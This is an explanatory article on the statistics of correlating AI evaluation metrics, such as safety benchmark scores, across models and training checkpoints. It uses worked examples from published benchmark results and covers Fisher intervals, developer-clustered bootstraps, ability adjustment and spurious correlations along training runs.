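# Whether relationships between AI evaluation metrics stay stable across training

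## What it means for two metrics to have a stable relationship

AI developers put each new model through many evaluations, and scores on different evaluations often rise and fall together. Developers might therefore use one score to predict another. Suppose a team has two safety tests for its language models, a quick one that runs automatically in an hour and a slow one that takes specialists several weeks. The team ran both tests on its last ten models, and those that did well on the quick test also did well on the slow one. An eleventh model now has a good score on the quick test, and the team would like to skip the slow one.

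Agreement between two tests on ten old models is not enough to establish whether it is safe to assume they will agree on an eleventh. The eleventh may have been trained on different data or with a new method, and the tests may no longer agree as a result.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company tracks dangerous capabilities, uses a version of this arrangement. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure stand-ins for the capability of concern. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour, provide further evidence on whether the automated results are right. If a model stays below preset levels on the automated tests, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The framework deals with what models can do rather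 than how safely they behave, but the inference is the same. OpenAI still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

### Terms

A metric is a number that an evaluation assigns to a model, such as its accuracy on an exam, its refusal rate (the share of harmful requests it declines) or its attack success rate (the share of attacks that get past its safeguards). A proxy metric stands in for one that is slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly, as the cheap test above does for the expensive one.

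A training run is one execution of a training procedure, from the model's starting weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to the last step. A checkpoint is the saved weights at a given step. A model family is a set of models that share a design and training recipe but differ in size, data, training stage or random seed. The random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. An ensemble is a set of runs that follow the same recipe and differ only in such chance elements. Machine-learning engineers often use "ensemble" for models whose outputs they average, but here the outputs are not combined.

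### Pearson, Spearman and the fitted line

Plot each model as a point, with its score $x_i$ on one metric and $y_i$ on the other. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages, and $u_i=x_i-\bar x$ and $v_i=y_i-\bar y$ for a model's deviations from them. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\;\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

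The coefficient runs from −1 (all points on a falling line) to 1 (all on a rising line). Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. If no two models tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks.

The least-squares line $\hat y = a + bx$ predicts the second metric from a score on the first. Its slope is $b=\sum_i u_i v_i/\sum_i u_i^2$ and its offset is $a=\bar y-b\bar x$.

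Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety benchmarks on the same models, and their scores will do for a worked example. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model stored records of what an AI agent did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe; the model's specificity is the share of harmless records it correctly judges harmless. Another, InjecAgent, gives the model the role of an agent with tools and plants malicious instructions in its material; robustness is one minus the attack success rate. Let specificity play the cheap test, $x$, and robustness the expensive one, $y$. The first five models in their table give:

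| Model | $x$ | $y$ | $x-\bar x$ | $y-\bar y$ | Product | Rank on $x$ | Rank on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | −0.452 | −0.318 | 0.144 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | −0.092 | 0.132 | −0.012 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.35 | −0.382 | −0.288 | 0.110 | 2 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.478 | 0.232 | 0.111 | 5 | 4 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.448 | 0.242 | 0.108 | 4 | 5 |

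The averages are 0.492 for $x$ and 0.638 for $y$. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 0.461, and the squared deviations add up to 0.788 for $x$ and 0.314 for $y$, so $r = 0.461/\sqrt{0.788\times 0.314} = 0.93$. Two models each differ by one rank between the metrics, so $\rho = 1-(6\times 2)/(5\times 24) = 0.90$. The slope is 0.461/0.788 = 0.585, and the offset is 0.638 − 0.585 × 0.492 = 0.350.

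Specificity is a worse proxy for robustness than it appears from these numbers. The line predicts a robustness of 0.82 for a model with a specificity of 0.80, but Mistral-Nemo, further down the same table, has that specificity and a robustness of 0.34. Over all eighteen models in the table, $r$ is 0.62.

A difference between Pearson and Spearman correlations can reveal a curved relationship or an extreme point. Pearson's coefficient measures only straight-line agreement. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper on substitute measures, gives an example in which one variable always rises with the other, but along a curve, and $r$ is only 0.78. Spearman's coefficient would be 1. Pearson's coefficient is also sensitive to a single extreme point. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), the correlation across seven models between the stability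 of a model's output and one measure of its correctness is 0.76 by Pearson and 0.50 by Spearman. Without one low-scoring model, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.28. The research organisation Epoch AI uses rank correlation to compare benchmarks because scores flatten out near the top of a test, which bends the relationship. However, ranks discard the distances between scores, which matter for a safety threshold.

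### Three correlations

A coefficient needs a set of points, and with trained models there are at least three sensible ways to collect them.

Across-model correlation uses one data point per finished model. It measures whether models that score high on one metric also tend to score high on the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it to measure how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with a capability composite, a single score that summarises several tests of general ability. The opening case also uses an across-model correlation, calculated from ten past models.

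Within-run correlation measures whether two metrics move together as a single model trains, using one point per checkpoint. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) uses 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model, between steps 120,000 and 700,000. Across these checkpoints, a measure of how widely the model's internal representations spread out has a correlation of 0.90 with the model's accuracy on mathematics problems and 0.95 with its success at writing code.

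Across-run correlation compares two metrics at a fixed training step, using one point per run in an ensemble. It measures whether runs that happen to score higher than their siblings on one metric also tend to score higher on the other. The idea comes from climate science. In *Reconsidering the relationship of the El Niño—Southern Oscillation and the Indian monsoon*, Drótos and colleagues (2018) took many simulations with the same physics and greenhouse-gas history but different starting conditions. For each year separately, they computed the correlation across simulations between a Pacific pressure difference and Indian rainfall. They avoided correlations over time because both averages shift as the climate warms. Similarly, two metrics that both improve during training will correlate along a run even if nothing else connects them.

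Correlations within training runs, across models and over pooled checkpoints can differ. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, wanted to replace tests that require a model to write out its answers with tests that need less compute. They tried replacing SQuAD, a reading test with free-text answers, with BoolQ, which has yes-or-no answers. The correlation between the two averaged 0.79 within runs but was −0.30 when they ranked the models against each other (p = 0.62), which gives no evidence that BoolQ can replace SQuAD for ranking models. Pooling all checkpoints of all models gave a correlation of 0.09. One would expect this pattern if the two scores followed a separate line for each model, with the lines differing in height or slope. Pooling can also make a substitute look better. For one multiple-choice version of a mathematics test, the correlation averaged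 0.48 within runs and was 0.90 when pooled.

A figure measured within one training run also can't simply be substituted for one measured across runs. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) relies on averages over time matching averages over seeds (ergodicity), but only after the training loss has levelled off. The paper describes this as hard to prove rigorously and offers a numerical check instead. The claim concerns average outputs, not correlations between metrics.

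### What can change

A relationship is stationary in the strict sense if the joint distribution of the two metrics (how often each pair of scores occurs together) stays the same across training steps and recipes. Few pairs of metrics will meet this definition, because developers train models to move the scores. A looser definition requires only that a stated feature of the relationship stay the same, so the choice of feature matters a great deal. The team with two tests needs the distribution of scores on the expensive test to stay the same among models *with a given score on the cheap test*. Drift is a change in the relationship, so there is no drift if a new model family scores higher on both metrics but its points scatter around the old line as before.

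Four features of the relationship can change: the strength of the correlation, the slope of the line, its offset, and the ordering of the models. Each row below changes the robustness scores of the five models above and keeps their specificity scores the same.

| Change to the expensive scores | New scores, in the same order | $r$ | ρ | Slope | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32, 0.77, 0.35, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
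| Strength: each model twice as far from the line | 0.27, 0.96, 0.29, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Slope: gaps between models halved | 0.48, 0.70, 0.49, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Offset: every model 0.28 lower | 0.04, 0.49, 0.07, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Ordering: the two Llama models trade scores | 0.35, 0.77, 0.32, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

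The offset row should worry the team most. The standard deviation of the five original robustness scores is 0.28, so this row describes a new family in which every model is one standard deviation less safe at the same proxy score. The correlation is the same as in the original family, because subtracting a constant from every $y_i$ also subtracts it from $\bar y$, and the formula uses only deviations from the mean. Suppose the team refuses to release any model with a robustness below 0.75. The old line predicts 0.92 and 0.90 for the two models with the highest specificity, so the team would release both, even though their actual scores are 0.59 and 0.60.

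Pooling the families does little to reveal the shift. Over all ten models, old and new, $r$ is 0.81. That figure alone might suggest a slightly noisier proxy, but the proxy has become systematically wrong in the dangerous direction. To catch the shift, the team has to run the expensive test on at least some new models and compare their scores with the old line's predictions.

Other sciences have long recognized that two measurements can correlate strongly even when their values differ. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, a guide to numerical data, gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly even though the numbers differ. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* warns that two clinical measurement methods can correlate highly and still not be interchangeable, because Pearson's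 coefficient ignores the size of the difference between them. Herein and colleagues studied shifts in the averages separately from the correlation. In several of their sets of simulations, they could not reject the hypothesis that the correlation was constant, even though the averages changed a lot.

Slope and strength are easy to confuse. The slope equals $r$ times the ratio of the standard deviations, $b = r\,s_y/s_x$, so either can move without the other. Ren and colleagues treat them as separate conditions: a safety benchmark lends itself to passing off capability gains as safety gains when both its correlation with capability and its slope are high. Bódai, Drótos and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear forced change and nonergodicity*, give a formula that splits the correlation into its parts. For a positive slope,

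$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(\dfrac{s_\xi}{b\,s_x}\right)^2}}$$

where $s_\xi$ is the standard deviation of the noise around the line. They applied it to the monsoon, but it is plain algebra for a linear relationship and holds for models as well. With a slope of 1 and noise of 1, $r$ is 0.71 when the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.89 when they have a standard deviation of 2. The line and the noise are identical in the two cases. A correlation can therefore rise or fall merely because someone tested a more or less varied set of models, and a changed coefficient does not by itself establish that the proxy has become better or worse at predicting anything.

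The ranking of models matters most to a team that only wants to pick the best of several candidates, and it can change during training even on a single metric. The *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), a contest to design tests that are informative early in training, scored entries partly on whether the ranking of models at around 200 billion tokens of training text persisted up to 1 trillion. It used Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs of models that keep their order with the number that swap. A test can do well on this measure without being useful for predicting any model's score on another test.

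### Steps, stages and generations

"Across training" covers three kinds of change. The smallest is change over the steps of a single run, where the data and objective may stay the same while the model improves. A cheap test might track an expensive one early on, then reach its ceiling while the expensive test's score keeps changing.

A bigger change comes between training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers or actions, and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. Each stage affects different metrics, so there is no general reason to expect a relationship from one stage to hold in the next. For example, fine-tuning a model on refusals could raise its refusal rate while barely changing its exam accuracy.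 Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's conversation matches human preferences, had a correlation of 64.2% with capability among base models, which have only been pretrained, and 78.7% among chat models, which have also been fine-tuned. The two groups were not the same models before and after fine-tuning, so the gap suggests that fine-tuning changes the correlation but doesn't measure its effect.

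The relationship may also change between model generations, when the design, data, scale and sequence of training stages may all change at once. The team's eleventh model is an example of a new generation. No series of checkpoints connects one generation to the next, so researchers can't track the relationship as it changes, and at first they may have only one new model to compare with the old line.

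In all three settings, an apparent change may simply result from having few models. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 over seven models. When they expanded the panel to eighteen, without any change to the models themselves, the correlation was +0.02. They then drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, and a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. A team that compared seven old models with seven new ones could therefore see a similarly large swing with no drift, so a claim of drift needs a formal test of constancy, not just two coefficients that differ.

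## Correlating two metrics across different models

Testing whether a correlation has changed requires a sound estimate of it. For finished models, this takes six steps: choose the models, orient both scores so that higher is better, measure both under one protocol, compute the coefficient, attach an interval to it, and adjust for general ability. Computing the coefficient is easy, but choices at the other steps can change the result substantially, in one case below from 0.62 to −0.05.

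### Choosing the models

The models used to compute the correlation should resemble the ones the team has to decide about, especially in their range of ability. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate highly when the models come from a wide span of years. Its data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Its data on Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, cover only models released since December 2024. Two benchmarks may well rank models from such a short period differently.

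A simple case gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose half the models are old and half are new. Within each half the two metrics are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but the new models average $D$ points higher on both. The correlation over all the models is then

$$r=\frac{D^2}{4+D^2}$$

With $D=3$, $r$ is 0.69. That looks like a useful proxy, but it is no help at all in choosing between two new models.

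Missing scores also change which models are compared. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models, but only 18 had valid scores on all three main benchmarks, partly because AgentHarm requires a model that can use tools. The remaining models are therefore not a random sample of the original set.

### Orienting and measuring the scores

Researchers have to subtract an attack success rate from one before correlating it with a refusal rate, or the correlation will have the wrong sign. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, lower accuracy is safer, but a model can score low either because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 666 of them. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so the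 model's score doesn't separate the two causes.

Developers' published scores can come from different protocols, with different questions, prompts, answer formats and scoring rules. Wang and colleagues therefore measured general knowledge themselves, giving every model the same 500 questions from the MMLU exam.

Desai and colleagues could check how much the protocol matters because fourteen of their benchmarks also appear in HELM, an earlier benchmark study. HELM gives models a few solved examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues gave none. On ten of the benchmarks, the two studies ranked their three shared models similarly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.74. On the other four, which accept a written answer only if it matches the reference exactly, the average was 0.25. Three models allow only a very rough comparison, but the models' answers also show a formatting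 problem. The instructions for one test asked for a single word, although 52 of its questions needed two, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues dropped these four benchmarks because the scores depended on formatting rather than ability.

### An interval for the coefficient

It is awkward to build an interval directly around $r$. The coefficient can't exceed 1, so its sampling distribution is skewed, and its spread depends on the true correlation, which nobody knows. For $n$ independent models whose scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with true correlation $r_0$, the variance of $r$ is approximately

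$$\operatorname{Var}(r)\approx\frac{(1-r_0^2)^2}{n-1}$$

The statistician Ronald Fisher looked for a function $f$ that would make the spread the same whatever the true correlation. To a first approximation, applying $f$ multiplies the variance by $f'(r_0)^2$. The factor $(1-r_0^2)^2$ therefore cancels if $f'(r_0)=1/(1-r_0^2)$, and integrating gives

$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

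The variance of $z$ is then about $1/(n-1)$. A more exact expansion adds a term close to $2/(n-1)^2$ when the correlation is small, and the sum is nearly $1/(n-3)$. The standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, and the 95% interval on this scale is $z\pm1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$. Applying the inverse function, tanh, to both ends gives an interval for the correlation.

Take the correlation of −0.64 that Wang and colleagues first saw with seven models:

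- $z=\operatorname{artanh}(-0.64)=-0.758$
- The standard error is $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$, so the margin is $1.96\times0.5=0.98$.
- On the $z$ scale, the interval runs from −1.738 to 0.222.
- Converted back, it runs from −0.94 to +0.22.

The results from the seven models are therefore consistent with both an almost perfect trade-off and a weak positive relationship. The team would need around 140 models to estimate a correlation of this size to within about 0.1 either way.

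The interval is only approximate because −0.64 is a Spearman coefficient, and Fisher derived the method for Pearson's coefficient and normally distributed scores. Ranks are evenly spaced, and with seven untied models ρ can change only in steps of 1/28. Spearman's coefficient also tends to vary more from sample to sample than Pearson's. A common correction replaces the variance $1/(n-3)$ with $(1+\rho^2/2)/(n-3)$, which widens the interval to between −0.95 and +0.31.

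Correlations across very few models can be high but mean little. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared 160 benchmarks with 55 sets of human ratings, using four Llama 2 chat models. It found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preferences, while safety ratings went in the opposite direction. With only four models, even a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 1.00, using the Fisher transformation. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so about 370 of the 8,800 pairs of benchmarks and ratings would agree perfectly on the order even if the two were unrelated. The four models also differ mainly in size, so any metrics that increase with size will correlate with each other.

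### Models from one developer

The standard error is calculated as if every model were an independent observation, but models from the same developer are not independent. They often share training data, methods and even starting weights, so if one is unusual, the others may well be unusual in the same way. The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues studied came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

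The simplest check is to leave out each developer in turn. The correlation of 0.62 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent robustness, the cheap and expensive tests of the earlier example, has a Fisher interval from 0.22 to 0.84, which would seem to settle that it is positive. Recomputing $r$ from Wang and colleagues' scores without each developer gives:

| Developer left out | Models remaining | $r$ |
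|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.62 |
| Meta | 15 | −0.05 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 0.58 |
| Amazon | 16 | 0.61 |
| Mistral | 15 | 0.79 |
| Any of the four with a single model | 17 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The whole correlation comes from Meta's three Llama models, which score low on both metrics. Among the other fifteen models, specificity does not linearly predict robustness. The team could not have seen this from the Fisher interval, because its formula uses only $r$ and $n$.

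An analyst can get an interval that allows for dependence by resampling developers instead of models, a method called the cluster bootstrap. With eight developers, the analyst draws eight times at random with replacement and includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn. Some developers appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst computes the coefficient, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Wang and colleagues did this for a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test over 19 models, after adjusting for general ability. Fisher's formula would give an interval from 0.38 to 0.89, but the cluster bootstrap gave one from 0.17 to 0.97. Even this wider interval is rough, because eight developers are few to resample.

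### Building a capability composite

Better-trained and larger models do better at most things, including many safety tests. Ren and colleagues built the capability composite with which they compared safety benchmarks in four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics, and arranged them in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
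2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark wouldn't count for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They found the first principal component, which is the set of weights $w$ that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
4. They gave each model the composite score $Bw$, its weighted sum.

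The variance of the weighted sum is $w^{\mathsf T}Rw$, where $R$ is the matrix of correlations between the benchmarks. The weights that maximise it are the eigenvector of $R$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, and the composite accounts for $\lambda_1/12$ of the total variance. Ren and colleagues used rank correlations for $R$.

The composite is close to a plain average. Equal weights would give a variance of $1+11\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two different benchmarks. Ren and colleagues report an average of 0.675 for chat models, so equal weights would capture $8.43/12$, or 70.2%, of the variance, compared with 70.8% for their component. A team that can't run twelve benchmarks on dozens of models can therefore average a few standardised scores instead, as Wang and colleagues did with MMLU and GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions.

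Composite scores only have meaning relative to the other models in the matrix, so adding new models would change all of them. The scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model.

Ren and colleagues then oriented each safety benchmark so that higher was safer and computed its Spearman correlation with the composite. Some of the results for chat models in 2024 were:

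| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with composite |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
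| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general ability, and argued that safety research should favour metrics that do not correlate highly with scale. The name of the property a benchmark measured was a poor guide to whether it tracked ability. For example, two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, differed widely in their correlation with accuracy on MMLU, which was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score contains a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so it measures ability as well as calibration.

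These correlations come from a set of models that includes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon, and they may be quite different for the models of 2026. Ren and colleagues recommended that developers reassess benchmarks regularly as training techniques change. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but 26 models are too few to justify such a sharp cutoff. The Fisher interval for Discrim-Eval runs from −0.06 to 0.64, even before any adjustment for the inclusion of eight Qwen models. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

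### Adjusting for general ability

If two safety tests both follow general ability, they will correlate even if nothing else connects them. A partial correlation measures how strongly they still correlate after controlling for ability. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on both metrics and on the composite measure of ability. They then fitted a line that predicts a model's rank on each metric from its rank on the composite, and kept the residuals, which are the actual ranks minus the predicted ranks. A positive residual means a model does better on that metric than its ability would suggest. The partial correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

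The five models from the earlier example are enough to show the arithmetic. Here $x$ is R-Judge balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on harmless records and its accuracy on unsafe ones), $y$ is InjecAgent robustness, and $c$ is the GPQA score, used as a proxy for general ability.

| Model | Rank on $x$ | Rank on $y$ | Rank on $c$ | Residual of $x$ | Residual of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
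| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 2 | 4 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| o3-mini | 4 | 4 | 5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Nova-Lite | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Without ties, the slope of each line equals the rank correlation with $c$, which is 0.60 for $x$ and 0.50 for $y$. For example, Llama-3.1-8B is 2 places below the middle rank on ability, so the line predicts that it will be 1.2 places below the middle on $x$. It is 1 place below, so its residual is 0.2. The rank correlation between $x$ and $y$ is 0.70 before the adjustment and 0.30 after it.

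Some analysts skip the second ranking and compute Pearson's coefficient on the residuals. That is the same as using the formula

$$r_{xy\cdot c}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

with rank correlations throughout, and here it gives 0.58. With so few models, the gap between 0.30 and 0.58 is no surprise, but anyone who reports a partial rank correlation should say which version they used.

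The adjustment removes only what the composite measures. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning in exam form, so a skill such as planning or using tools can still raise both safety scores and leave a partial correlation. Errors in the composite can also leave one. If two tests each correlate 0.8 with true ability and have nothing else in common, they correlate 0.64 with each other. If the composite correlates 0.9 with true ability, each test correlates 0.72 with the composite, and the formula gives a partial correlation of $(0.64-0.52)/(1-0.52)=0.25$, whereas controlling for true ability itself would give zero.

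Adjusting also reduces precision. With one control variable, the standard error on Fisher's scale rises to about $1/\sqrt{n-4}$. Wang and colleagues estimated that their panel gave them an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. They found no significant partial correlation, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Whether to adjust for general ability depends on what the team wants to know. The raw correlation is relevant for predicting the slow test's score on a model much like the old ones, even if the correlation exists only because both scores vary with ability. The partial correlation is relevant if the team already has a capability score and wants to know whether the quick test adds anything to it. It also helps the team judge how far to trust the quick test later, because if the two tests agree only because both depend on general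 ability, a new safety method that changes one score without changing ability could break the agreement.

### How well benchmarks agree with each other

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and computed the rank correlation for each pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, 0.68 for pairs in different categories, and 0.73 overall. A methods paragraph on Epoch's web page swaps the first two figures, almost certainly by mistake, since the page's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give the higher figure for pairs in the same category. Some pairs have only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% Fisher confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.98, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the correlation for any single pair.

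Epoch takes this agreement as support for a single index of capability. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, but a high correlation is expected because Epoch calculates the index from them.

Desai and colleagues extended the comparison to safety by running 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped the four benchmarks with formatting problems and four more on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one. They computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of the remaining 48, and resampled whole model families to get intervals. Resampling families is a milder correction than resampling developers, because Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, for example, count as separate families.

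The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Correlations between benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Results for individual questions were similar. Desai and colleagues predicted whether each model would answer a question correctly, using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities for benchmarks on the same concept improved the score by 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety. Describing two tests as measuring "refusal" therefore doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other.

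Desai and colleagues point out that refusal or bias may cover several behaviours that have little to do with each other, so weak agreement doesn't have to mean that the safety benchmarks are bad. Among capability benchmarks, apart from those for summarisation, tests of different concepts agreed with each other as well as tests of the same concept did. A "reasoning" score may therefore measure little that a "knowledge" score doesn't. General ability could account for much of this overlap, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for it. They suggest removing the first principal component from every benchmark as a next step.

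Two scores can also correlate because the tests are marked the same way. Desai and colleagues estimated how much the correlation between two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal depended on sharing a concept and on sharing a scoring method. They counted judging by a language model as one method and all other scoring as another. The coefficient was 0.53 for a shared method and −0.06 for a shared concept. A team that uses a language model to judge both its quick and slow tests should check whether the scores still correlate when people mark a sample of the answers.

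The better agreement among capability benchmarks holds for both older and newer models. The gap was 0.21 for the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for the 26 released later. With so few models in each half, the increase may just be sampling error.

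## Following two metrics through one training run

A single training run supplies far more data points than a panel of finished models. A developer who saves fifty checkpoints and runs both tests on each has fifty pairs of scores, all from the same model design and training recipe. But most scores rise as training proceeds, which is enough to make two unrelated metrics correlate.

Six invented checkpoints show how strong this effect can be:

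| Checkpoint | $x$ | $y$ | Change in $x$ | Change in $y$ | $x$ minus its trend | $y$ minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 18 | – | – | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 31 | 29 | 0 | 11 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 28 | 9 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 44 | 37 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 43 | 36 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| 6 | 51 | 47 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first metric gains 4 points per checkpoint and the second gains 5, and the fluctuations around these two trend lines are unrelated by construction. The score levels still correlate at 0.91, but the correlation is exactly zero for both the changes from one checkpoint to the next and the departures from the trend lines.

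If steady trends add a variance of $S^2$ to each score and unrelated noise adds $\sigma^2$, the correlation between the scores' levels is about $S^2/(S^2+\sigma^2)$. This correlation is 0.89 for two scores that each rise 20 points over a run, with noise of 2 points per checkpoint.

The way developers choose benchmarks makes the scores more likely to correlate along a training run. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, tested which of ten Hindi benchmarks gave a useful signal while they trained a small language model. One of their criteria was the Spearman correlation between a benchmark's score and the training step, which was above 0.5 for most of the ten. This is a sensible way to find tests that register progress, but it also selects tests that share a trend, so a later finding that they correlate along the run is partly a result of the selection.

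### Random walks

Two metrics can have a misleading correlation without sharing an upward trend. In *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series*, the statistician Udny Yule (1926) studied high correlations between quantities that vary over time and have no sensible connection. He called one of these correlations "simply sheer nonsense", as quoted in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, a 2016 paper on statistical misspecification.

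The standard model of the problem is the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a new random shock. Training resembles a random walk in one respect. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the last, so a batch of data that happens to improve a skill can have a lasting effect.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and tested each pair for a relationship at the 5% significance level. The result was significant for 76 pairs out of 100, when only about 5 should have been. When they tested the changes instead of the levels, it was significant for 8. They then added independent noise to each walk, which is closer to a benchmark score measured with error, and the counts were 64 for levels and 8 for changes. They also cite a regression of British consumption on investment-type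 spending and the money stock that explained 99% of the variance in levels but none of the variance in changes.

Adding checkpoints or using rank correlation doesn't prevent spurious correlations. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) simulated 5,000 pairs of independent random walks with 2,000 values each. Pearson's coefficient was above 0.5 in absolute value for 40% of the pairs, and Spearman's for 37%. The average squared correlation was nearly the same for walks of 100, 500 and 2,000 values. At 2,000 values, the conventional 5% threshold for Spearman's coefficient is 0.044, but independent walks exceeded it about 95% of the time. A correct threshold would be about 0.81.

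If the walks also drift upward, as learning curves usually do, their correlation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, because the drift eventually exceeds the random movement.

### Why fifty checkpoints are not fifty observations

Series that return to a fixed average are better behaved. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of a score's departure from its average that carries over to the next checkpoint. If $\phi$ is below 1 for both metrics, the correlation between independent series does settle around zero as they get longer, as *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) explains. It settles slowly, however. Granger and Newbold quote a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall for the variance over $T$ checkpoints:

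$$\operatorname{Var}(r)\approx\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_x\phi_y}{1-\phi_x\phi_y}$$

For independent observations the variance would be about $1/T$. The checkpoints are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent observations, the effective sample size:

$$T_{\text{eff}}=T\cdot\frac{1-\phi_x\phi_y}{1+\phi_x\phi_y}$$

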